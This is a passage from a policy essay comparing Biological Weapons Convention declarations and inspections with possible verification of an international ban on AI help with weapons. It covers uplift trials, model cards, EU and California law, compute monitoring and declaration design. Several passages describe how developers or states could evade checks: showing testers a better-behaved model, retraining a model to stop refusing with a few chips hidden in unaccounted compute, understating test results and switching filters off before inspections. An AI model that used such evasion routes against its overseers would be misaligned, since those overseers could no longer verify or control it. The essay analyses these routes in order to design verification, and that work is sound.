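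Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its conclusion. His complaint is fair, because the estimate of time saved nearly doubled in two months. A reader of the card cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 or 60 days would have crossed the threshold, or whether only the feasibility score counts.

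Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 means. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the company's August 2026 risk report, says the threshold used to apply to models that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. It now applies to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges in the risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, yet they do not meet the new threshold. The company may have good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is loose wording. But a reader who sees "not crossed" on both this year's card and last year's could conclude that nothing had changed.

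That article's headline refers to a different admission, that Anthropic had processed 133 million chats with contractors while its biological weapons filters were off. A model card describes safeguards at release, so readers could not have learned from it alone that a group of users was getting the model without them. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic reported it, which counts in the company's favour but also shows how much readers depend on what a company is willing to disclose.

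The weapons finding has had little outside checking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's external testers but does not explain what each one tested. The card's summary cites outside testing to support its findings on AI research ability but mentions none for weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* is an independent assessment of how Anthropic reached the same CB-2 conclusion about another model, Mythos 5.1. It relies on public evidence and points out that Anthropic's judgement depends on tests that take a great deal of expert labour. Such a review can find weak reasoning but can't repeat the tests, though few CBM returns get even that much attention.

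### OpenAI's declaration

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The company treats all three as "High" in biological and chemical risk under its own policy and says it applied corresponding safeguards.

OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's similar model can't reduce the measured uplift. But the comparison becomes more artificial every year as ordinary search engines and software improve.

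OpenAI can treat a model as High without having measured its uplift and found it above the threshold. The company applied the High safeguards to an earlier product, described in *ChatGPT agent*, while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. This is sensible caution for a company deciding what to release. From the same label in a treaty, other governments would learn that the developer was worried, but not how much help the model gives.

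OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with a mixture of harmless and dangerous biology prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that the model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio notes that the best results come from combining the model's own training with filters around it.

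This result is useful because readers can compare an outsider's number with the company's claim that its safeguards are sufficient. But SecureBio tested by invitation, so its report has the same limits as the Convention's peer reviews.

In a version of the card from the models' preview stage, OpenAI also says that it showed American government officials its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At their request, it first released the models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government.

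### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are largely missing from the international formats but report under domestic rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an earlier edition of the report card, concludes that Chinese firms have stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators because China has binding requirements on content labelling and incident reporting, along with voluntary national standards on risk management. Content labels do not help in judging weapons risk, but incident reports might if foreigners could see them.

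The Chinese document most like a Western system card is an assessment of severe risks in a range of recent models, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The laboratory used yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk. It found no model over a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and it said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work. The assessment is about as candid as the American cards, but the laboratory was largely testing other organisations' models rather than declaring the limits and safeguards of its own product, as a company does.

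Weak disclosure also occurs outside China. Axios reported that reviewers for the summer 2026 index gave failing grades to DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from Europe. Anthropic came first with a C+.

### How far a measured uplift can be trusted

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds both concern people with little expertise. The best public experiment on such people, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, had ambiguous results. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and set them five laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet.

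Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Measured uplift was therefore

5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

Nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. A standard 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with the model nearly doubling a novice's chances or reducing them.

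Other results from the same trial look more worrying. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, which means growing living cells in a dish, 69% of people with AI succeeded, against 55% of those without it, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish.

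A developer that wanted to declare no uplift could truthfully cite the first result, and a critic could just as truthfully cite the 1.4. A treaty would have to settle in advance which measure counts.

It would also need bigger trials. Suppose that AI really did double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

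7.84 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317,

or four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They needed a summer of laboratory time for 153 people, and more than half a year passed between the start of the trial and publication. Developers release new models faster than that, so a full trial of every model before release is hardly practical. The trial also leaves out the more capable models that developers have released since, and it was never meant to measure help for experts, which is what CB-2 is about.

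### What the law now requires

The European Union has gone furthest in making this kind of reporting compulsory. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, which would remove some of the vagueness in the voluntary frameworks. The Commission's right to evaluate a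 model comes close to the inspection power that the Convention never had, but it is only months old, and the Act excludes systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

In the United States, the binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. As METR's extract shows, large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. What companies promised voluntarily in Seoul is now law for these developers. They still decide what their frameworks contain, but they break the law if they ignore them. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the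 maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, the companies will use internal controls and outside auditors, but the agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

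### What governments tell one another

Companies make nearly all of these disclosures, to the public or to a domestic regulator. None of the six CBM forms mentions AI, and the EU and California laws do not require governments to tell other states about the systems their armed forces or intelligence agencies use. The system cards are therefore of little use as a public record of what governments themselves are doing.

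The main exception so far is an arrangement between the United States and China. After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. As announced, the incident channel looks more like the Convention's Article V than like the CBMs. It lets each government raise something that has already gone wrong, but it doesn't provide a regular account of what either country has built. It might still matter a lot in a crisis, since it connects the two countries where most of the leading developers are based.

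Members of the Convention have heard directly from AI developers. On 20 August 2026, during the Working Group's ninth session, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, held a briefing with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It was scheduled for 45 minutes, before the day's formal meeting, according to UNODA's programme. The speakers were to explain what current AI systems can and can't do that is relevant to biological risk, how fast this is changing, and what the evidence supports.

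The organisers claimed in their description that the most advanced AI was beginning to lower barriers of planning and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people normally learn by doing. The novice trial gives that claim some support, mostly from the cell culture task, but does not establish it.

The briefing was a side event, outside the formal negotiations. The companies took on no obligation by speaking, and the governments attending did not have to report on any models of their own.

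## Whether the comparison between biology and AI holds

The comparison works better for a finished AI model than for the work of making one. Once someone has copied a model's files, other governments face much the same problem as with a microbe in a freezer, because both are small, easy to hide and useful in lawful research. But training a leading model first takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that are hard to conceal. At that stage the nuclear treaties, under which inspectors check plants and records of nuclear material, are a closer match. Some of the disagreement over what the Convention teaches about AI comes from people thinking of different stages.

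### Feature by feature

The last column of the table is a judgement about which case an outside checker would find easier.

| Feature | Biology under the Convention | AI weapons assistance | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it an offence | The purpose of the work | The user's purpose, or how much the system helps | About the same |
| Lawful uses | Medicine, farming, industry | Almost any kind of desk work, including biology | Biology |
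| People needed to cheat | Tens of thousands in the Soviet case, far fewer today | A large company to train a leading model, a few people to alter a copy | Depends on the stage |
| Commercial secrets | Strains, yields, production methods | Model files, training methods, customers' chats | About the same |
| Pace of change | Years, with forms little changed since 1991 | Months | Biology |
| Visible sites | Ordinary laboratories and factories | Large computing centres for training, almost any server for running a copy | AI, until release |
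| Number of places | Thousands in the United States alone | A few leading developers, with many others behind them | AI |
| Direct testing | A sample identifies the microbe, not the plan for it | Testers can question the model and score its answers | AI |
| Copying | Takes skill, equipment and a living sample | Almost free, and exact | Biology |
| Who holds the object | Governments, universities and companies | Mostly companies | Unclear |

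### What the two cases share

Even before AI, it was hard to define the object that a ban on biological weapons should cover. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) argues that a biological weapon may now be a workflow of data, design tools, made-to-order DNA and repeated experiments. The Convention covers the malicious product at the end but does not address the activities that lead up to it. Using an AI system to help plan the work is one of those activities.

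*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because outsiders cannot easily tell AI's military uses from its civilian ones and because AI is deeply built into both armies and ordinary life. The two criteria come from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, and puts AI in the worst position on all of them. It describes chemistry and biology as having partly separable uses and observable facilities, and AI as inseparable and unobservable.

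This comparison makes biology seem easier to verify than it is. Visitors to Biopreparat saw the facilities and still left without proof, and Iraq passed off a weapons plant as a feed factory. The comparison also makes AI seem harder to verify than it is, because software needs machines to run on and testers can examine it. Both papers are mainly about limiting military or very advanced AI itself. A ban on weapons assistance would leave the technology in civilian hands and restrict one kind of help, which is narrower and probably easier to agree on.

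Verification can expose commercial secrets in both fields. *The Manhattan Trap* cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because whatever reveals compliance tends to reveal other things a state wants to protect. At the vaccine plant, the logs that explain the 80 missing days also show the company's yields. An AI test could reveal less, since testers can report a score without seeing the model's files or training methods. They would have to keep the questions secret, though, because a good test on making weapons is also useful to someone who wants to make one.

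The science has also advanced faster than the paperwork in both fields. Giordano wants the Convention to have a "living" annex on new technology that members revise on a fixed schedule. Its signs of suspicious activity would cover processes and scale as well as biological agents. An AI equivalent would need revision much more often, because Anthropic's estimate of the expert time its models save nearly doubled in two months.

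### Where AI differs

The difference from biology that most helps inspectors is that they can test how an AI model behaves. They can ask it questions, score the answers, and repeat the test with the safeguards off. A ban on weapons assistance would concern how much help a system gives, so these tests measure the thing in dispute, which a swab from a fermenter cannot do.

Confirming that testers have the right model is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, why testing a company's public product is not enough. The company may run other models that outsiders never see. It may also recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and show them a better-behaved system. Outsiders may also need a model's history, for instance to learn whether its safeguards never worked or somebody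 trained them away.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to copying. Microbes multiply, but a thief with a stolen vial still has to keep the culture alive, grow it and avoid infection, and much of that skill comes only with practice. A copied model works exactly as well as the original. If a developer or a thief publishes the files, no inspector can get them back, and a register of who holds them soon becomes useless. Nuclear treaties have never had to deal with this, because a state that hands over a kilogram of uranium no longer has it.

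AI also raises more concern about some weapons than others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because the materials are relatively easy to obtain and the information is widely available. It rates the nuclear danger lower because the materials are so hard to get. Controls on uranium would therefore still protect people if a model gave good advice about building a nuclear bomb, but there is much less protection in biology if a model's safeguards fail. Giordano would strengthen that protection by having companies that make DNA to order screen the sequences and check who is buying.

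Private ownership of AI has both drawbacks and advantages for verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while competing companies lead in AI and may undervalue national interests. But a company in an open country has employees who can resign and talk, as well as regulators, investors and customers who ask questions. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect before he could tell anyone about Biopreparat. Companies in closed countries, and models that armies build for themselves, would be much more like the Soviet case.

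### The case that verification is essential

Wasil and colleagues compare the Convention with the nuclear and chemical treaties, the START agreements on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and an export control arrangement. They conclude that verification is essential, and they blame the Convention's failure to detect the Soviet programme on its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. Their argument for AI is mainly about incentives, since advanced AI may bring a large strategic advantage and governments are unlikely to hold back just because a rival promises to. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study done mostly under contract to OpenAI, adds that weak checks give each member a reason to cheat before the others do.

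The record of inspected treaties is less reassuring than this suggests, and Wasil and colleagues report it fairly. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council. In August 2022, Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it suspended its participation the following February. The treaty expired in February 2026.

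Inspectors in Syria gave other governments an official finding, which nobody managed to do for thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but they could not ensure that it had consequences. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than that verification is "essential". Members will struggle to prove a breach if they cannot verify compliance, but being able to verify it may not be enough to stop one.

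*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, lists the Convention with the chemical and nuclear treaties among agreements that include third-party verification, but the Convention has none. A reader who relied on that list would think inspectors had failed to catch Biopreparat, and might conclude that inspecting AI developers was pointless.

### The case that the ban worked anyway

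Richard Guthrie draws a more hopeful lesson in an August 2026 CBW Events report. He accepts that the Convention is weak on paper, but points out that biological weapons "did not become widespread" during a half-century when many commentators feared they would. He gives the Convention much of the credit.

A nearly universal ban can lower the value of a weapon even when nobody checks for violations. A government that breaks the ban has to hide its weapons, which makes them much less useful, because it cannot parade them, sell them openly or frighten an enemy with them while denying that they exist. Baker observes that deterrence and prestige push states to announce their nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union could not announce its anthrax. On this view, the ban's critics pay too much attention to the cheats they know about.

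In the same report, however, Guthrie says that additional measures are clearly needed because the science has changed so much since the 1970s.

The argument is weak because the Convention banned something its most powerful members said they did not want. Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty to sign, so the Convention cannot have caused the largest known act of restraint. We also cannot know how many states would have built biological weapons without it. And an observer in 1985 could have written in good faith that these weapons were not spreading, while tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, part of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

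The low demand for biological weapons carries over to AI weapons assistance only in part. Developers earn almost nothing from helping people make anthrax, and governments have little to gain from letting a chatbot teach strangers to do it. Most leading companies already try to block such help without a treaty. But the same companies badly want models that are good at biology, and so do drug firms and defence ministries. Filters that stop terrorists also turn away some legitimate scientists, who may then go to a competitor. So a developer that sincerely doesn't want to sell weapons advice can still have reasons to loosen its safeguards.

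The disgrace attached to biological weapons may not carry over as well to AI. Nobody can openly sell a germ bomb, but a company can advertise its model's skill in biology as an achievement, and in most cases it would be one.

### Nuclear arms control as the better model

Many writers compare AI to nuclear weapons instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because they have binding duties and inspectors.

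Baker makes the fullest argument, based on the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were members, and none acquired them as a member. North Korea withdrew several years before it had a bomb. But the older safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria because negotiators had designed them for declared plants. Some negotiators had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find the hidden ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb, partly by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Baker knows of no major failure where the additional protocol has since been in force.

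In this comparison, advanced chips take the place of uranium. Both are specialised, hard to make and countable, and the supply of leading chips is even more concentrated. Baker says two preparations would make large AI training about as hard to check as things states have managed to check before. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and governments would need to set up an early, incomplete system with authority to expand. The IAEA's checks covered only research and experimental reactors at first, then all declared plants, and much later undeclared ones. The Convention's declarations never expanded this way because every change needed a consensus, which members rarely reached.

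Later technical work by Baker, Kulp and colleagues describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data moving between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to evade all of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather nearly all AI chips into declared and monitored sites. Its drafters think this is currently the only feasible option short of destroying the chips, because today's chips have limited security features.

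There are good reasons to doubt that the nuclear record will transfer to AI, because nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements. Under a 1987 missile treaty, they used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour the nuclear model, say that AI has no comparable way to spot a harmful system in advance, and that research into the inner workings of models is not mature enough to provide one. Baker adds that enrichment plants release particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

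The record is also limited. The strengthened safeguards have had one serious test, in Iran, where inspectors found traces of undeclared work but not its details. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under those safeguards had undeclared material. Nuclear negotiators also knew what the weapon had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and suggest that governments could try confidence-building measures now. The Convention's members have practised this kind of voluntary openness since 1987.

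### What a monitored computing site could reveal

Instruments can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb-grade uranium, but a training run has no similar marker to show whether the model can help make weapons. Much of what a model learns about viruses is useful for making both vaccines and weapons, and it learns the two skills from many of the same texts. Chip counts and power meters would show how long the machines ran, but not which ability the model gained.

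Monitoring could, however, link a model to its declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one method, in which the checker records a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a computing centre. The operator later has to show that the declared work would have produced exactly that traffic. If it matches the recorded fingerprint, the checker can be satisfied that the cluster did nothing undeclared. Testers could then examine the model from that run, knowing that the company had not substituted a weaker one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues give an example of a rule this would support, under which developers test each new leading model for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction and address unmanageable risks before wide release.

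Inspectors would still have to rely on the tests to judge whether an AI system helps with weapons, and the problems with baselines and thresholds would remain. Site monitoring would only make it harder to cheat on the tests. Purchase records played a similar role in Iraq.

A larger problem is that the likeliest breach would be small. Baker, Kulp and colleagues confine themselves to work that uses thousands of leading chips for several months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run takes 10,000 chips and 90 days:

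10,000 × 90 = 900,000 chip-days.

Now suppose that someone can retrain the finished model to stop refusing requests, or to learn from a specialist set of laboratory data, using 64 chips for three days (192 chip-days). If monitors can account for 99% of the computing, the unexplained 1% is 9,000 chip-days, enough for 46 such retrainings.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could confirm compliance with a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily with a rule about all of it. They also say it is unclear whether a leading model has to run at large scale to be dangerous, and advising a handful of people would take very little computing. Two of their verification layers, checks inside chips and taps on the data passing between chips, might detect small uses because they could monitor everything a chip does. Both still need substantial research to prevent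 a determined state from getting round them. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but they work best against large conspiracies. Even Biopreparat, a very large one, ran for sixteen years before a senior member defected.

### Cheaper and scattered training

A treaty about the AI race would follow the largest training runs, which keep growing. A weapons-assistance ban would be different, because part of it concerns a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice make a known agent. That level gets cheaper to reach as methods improve. Suppose the computing it requires falls to a third each year, again an invented figure, and starts at 10,000 chips for a run of fixed length. The number of chips needed is then

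10,000 → 3,333 → 1,111 → 370

after one, two and three years. By the third year the run would be too small for a system that watches clusters of thousands.

Baker proposes lowering the threshold as methods improve. But each reduction would extend monitoring to more owners, eventually including universities, small firms and people with home computers, which would be far more intrusive. Monitoring of this kind would give governments the time between when a few companies can build a model with a given ability and when many others can. A few years could help a lot if governments used them to extend DNA screening or prepare vaccines. Monitoring would stay effective longer for the newest abilities, such as doing the work of scarce weapons experts, if those continue to need the biggest training runs.

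Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that secret data centres will be hard to find and recommends tracking the chips. It also warns that checks may be very difficult to protect from adversaries who have highly capable AI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a project this year that trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet among participants who did not have to trust one another. Tracking chips from the factory would help against scattered training, but it would help less with the many chips companies have already sold.

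### How much one treaty can teach

Baker's figures show how little counting cheats can prove about whether inspections work. Seven members of the nuclear treaty, which has inspections, pursued the banned weapon. The two best-documented cases under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, are the Soviet Union and Iraq, and Iraq was not yet a full member. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that inspections encourage cheating.

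A more likely explanation is that more governments wanted nuclear weapons and that reactors are easier to find than laboratories. An undiscovered biological programme also counts as compliance. These effects can't be separated without a comparison group of states that faced the same threats and temptations under a biological treaty with inspections, or under no treaty, and no such group exists. Its absence weakens Guthrie's claims as well as those of Wasil and colleagues.

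Hatz suggests a more modest use for such histories. Even where the technologies differ a good deal, a comparison can supply concepts, help identify policies that will not work, and make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. The Convention is useful in this way because it provides nearly forty years of evidence about what governments write on forms that nobody checks, and a detailed record of how a negotiation over inspections failed. It cannot be used to estimate how many AI developers would cheat.

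The comparison is least informative about the people an AI ban would mostly be meant to stop. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes belonged to governments, which had budgets, buildings and officials who could defect. A weapons-assistance ban would also have to deal with a single customer or a small group with a copied model. Giordano points out that the Convention, as an agreement between states, leaves such people largely to national law. A 2004 Security Council resolution obliges every state to control them, but governments apply it unevenly.

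## How AI declarations could be designed in light of the record

A declaration under an AI weapons-assistance ban would have to start with developers, because a government can list the companies that train large models on its territory but not everyone who holds a copy of one. For each model, the declaration would name the developer, the uplift that testers measured and the safeguards in force. Companies would supply most of these facts, and governments would submit them and be accountable for them. Members of the Convention have already tried, or argued over, most ways of organising such an exchange of information.

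### Who files, and what goes in the return

The Convention asks every member for the same six forms, including small states with nothing to report. The alternative is to require a state to file only when its activity exceeds a set level, called a trigger. The negotiators of the 2001 protocol drafted triggers for biological sites, which greatly reduced the number of sites to declare. Mahley spoke of thousands of relevant American sites, but Pearson and colleagues report that when governments surveyed their own laboratories and factories in the 1990s, Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total.

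A trigger for AI declarations would probably be based on computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, describes a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a breach becomes possible and checks have to begin. The survey does not cover consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors.

Mahley objected to triggers because a violator could hide its work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". This is a serious problem for AI, because someone who retrains a finished model to stop refusing requests may need only a few dozen chips. A second trigger based on a model's ability, such as its score on a standard biology test, would cover some of these cases, but only if somebody runs the test.

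A reasonable compromise is to require a one-page return from every state and a full return from states above either trigger. A government would use the short return to state whether it has any developer or computing centre above the threshold. Mahley himself noted that such a rule helps in chemistry, because failing to declare a recognisable plant is enough to raise questions about it. Large computing centres are also recognisable, so leaving one out would be risky.

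Members also have to choose whether to require declarations or only request them. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) compares the Convention's declarations with the reports that states must file under the Security Council's 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Of 193 UN members, 185 (96%) have sent the compulsory first report, while 154 of the Convention's 189 members (81%) had filed at least one voluntary return by mid-2025. But only 124 states had followed the compulsory report with further information, and 38 had sent an action plan. The duty seems to have produced more first reports without keeping many states engaged afterwards.

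Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps under both systems mainly to a lack of staff and continuity, not to political resistance. A state with a frontier developer has plenty of officials, so if it didn't file, that would probably be because it didn't want to. A legal duty to file would make its silence a breach, which is a good reason to have one. But some governments may refuse to join if filing is mandatory, as the American doubts in August 2026 about even mentioning legally binding measures suggest.

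AI declarations need tighter rules for short returns than the Convention's "nothing new to declare" box, which lets Russia leave its incomplete 1992 account unchanged. A state with no AI developers should be able to tick a box saying so, which would make filing easy for small ministries. A state with developers should have to restate its models and safeguards in every declaration, because a company can change a safeguard within hours. Officials would find this tedious, but software could fill in their previous answers and ask them to confirm each one.

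AI declarations should be public by default, because about two thirds of the Convention's returns are closed to the public and few officials read them. The public version should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as which model gives the most help with weapons and which of its filters are weak. Governments could publish the list of models, the testers' names and whether each result was above the limit, and share the scores and weaknesses only with members. The test questions would stay with the testers.

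Military models are harder to deal with. Fujimoto and Benz write that it currently seems an "insurmountable hurdle" for countries with advanced AI and armed forces to open their military systems willingly. The first declarations would therefore probably omit these models. The form should at least require governments to disclose the omission, or readers will mistake a partial list for a complete one.

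### Questions, updates and votes

An AI secretariat should have two powers that the Convention's support unit lacks. It should be able to ask governments questions and to compare their declarations with other data, as inspectors in Iraq did with suppliers' records.

Software could do much of the comparing, but Smith and colleagues point out that the Convention has no body to receive such findings and no agreed way for a state to contest them. An AI treaty would need to settle this first. For example, the secretariat could send a question privately, give the state 30 days to answer, and then circulate both. Governments might treat any question as an accusation, as some of the officials Shearer and colleagues interviewed feared. The secretariat could reduce that risk by sending every state a few questions each year, even when its return looks perfect.

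AI declaration forms would go out of date within months, so changes to them could not wait for a Review Conference, as changes to the Convention's forms have since 2011. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better procedure for its technical annexes. A change recommended by its Executive Council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case it goes to the yearly conference, which can vote on it. Members used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok family of nerve agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could let a technical body revise the questions and tests in this way, while changes to the ban itself would still need ratification. Some governments will argue that they could end up disclosing things they never agreed to disclose. They are right, because objecting within 90 days protects them only if enough other members agree with them.

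Voting rules are the most contentious choice. One government's refusal ended the protocol talks in 2001, and the consensus rule prevented any finding on Russia's accusations against Ukraine in 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, also works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the group's control lists.

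The main objection to voting is that a power that expects to lose votes may stay out, and a ban without the United States or China would miss most of the leading developers. One possible way round this is a board like the IAEA's, which gives 13 of its 35 seats to states with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election. A similar board for AI could give both countries a permanent seat without a veto. Consensus would not guarantee that both countries stayed, either. The commission that ran New START decided by consensus between its two members, and Russia stopped attending.

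### A weak scheme now or a strong one later

Nuclear history suggests starting with a weak verification system. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake. The Convention's declarations are a counterexample, because no stronger system has followed them.

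Nuclear safeguards and the Biological Weapons Convention both had shocks in the early 1990s, but only the nuclear inspectors gained greater powers afterward. In the nuclear system, a board can act by vote and each state could accept the stronger checks separately, while the Convention's members had to agree on everything together.

Waiting for stronger measures has a poor record too. When the United States rejected the protocol, Mahley promised "other ideas and different approaches" within months, but twenty-five years later the Convention still has no inspectors.

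A weak AI scheme therefore seems worth accepting if a majority can strengthen it later, but much less so if every change would need consensus. Governments might want to strengthen it quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, or a near miss, could push rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Having a trained secretariat and a tested declaration form by then would save years.

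### One state, three breaches

Suppose a state with two frontier developers, Alder and Birch, has joined the ban. The ban requires developers to keep biology filters on all their models and to get outside approval for any model with an uplift of 10 percentage points or more. The state files its return on 15 April and breaches the ban in three ways.

- Alder has trained a model with strong biology skills for the defence ministry, and the government leaves it off the list.
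- Birch measured an uplift of 15 points for its new model, but it reports 4, a figure from an earlier, weaker version. The government passes this on without checking.
- In June, Birch switches off the biology filters for one large customer that has complained about refusals.

With a form like the Convention's, other governments would learn none of this. They would receive a list of models, a low uplift figure and a statement that the filters were on. The return would matter only if someone, such as a Birch employee, later leaked the real result, because the false 4 would already be on record and hard to explain away.

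A secretariat with access to other data would do better, particularly on the secret model. Say that sales records show that Alder has 20,000 leading chips. Over a year these provide

20,000 × 365 = 7.3 million chip-days,

and the declared work accounts for 5.9 million. The missing 1.4 million chip-days include 900,000 for the defence model, but they also include repairs, idle time and failed runs. Alder could say that it was all idle time, and many honest companies would have a gap of this kind.

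Outside testers could check the understated result by using Birch's public product, and find that it answers laboratory questions about as well as models whose developers declared 12 to 16 points. Birch would reply, fairly, that written tests are a poor guide to success in a laboratory, as the trial by Hong and colleagues showed. The secretariat would suspect Birch of understating its result but could not settle the question. It would probably not notice the June change, because the filters still work for everyone except one customer.

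A scheme like the 2001 protocol would add clarification, visits and investigations. Investigators at Alder could ask for the records of what ran on the chips. The company could copy the model elsewhere and delete the original in an afternoon, but to hide this it would need job logs, power bills and staff rosters that all matched its false account. The defence ministry might refuse access to part of the site. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and can also make the refusal itself a breach.

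Birch's test result would be the easiest to expose. Investigators could run their own questions on the stored model with the filters off. They would not have time to repeat a trial with human volunteers, which takes months, but a few hours of questions would show that the model was much stronger than the version that produced the declared figure.

The filters would be the hardest to check, even for investigators. The composite text allowed at least 12 hours' notice of a full investigation, and Birch could restore the filters in minutes. The investigators would need records of Birch's past settings or a customer willing to talk.

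The table gives invented but plausible chances of exposing each breach. The last row assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently.

| Breach | Convention-type form | Form that a secretariat checks | Protocol-type scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared model | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Understated test result | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Filters off for one customer | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| At least one of these | 0% | 47% | 90% |

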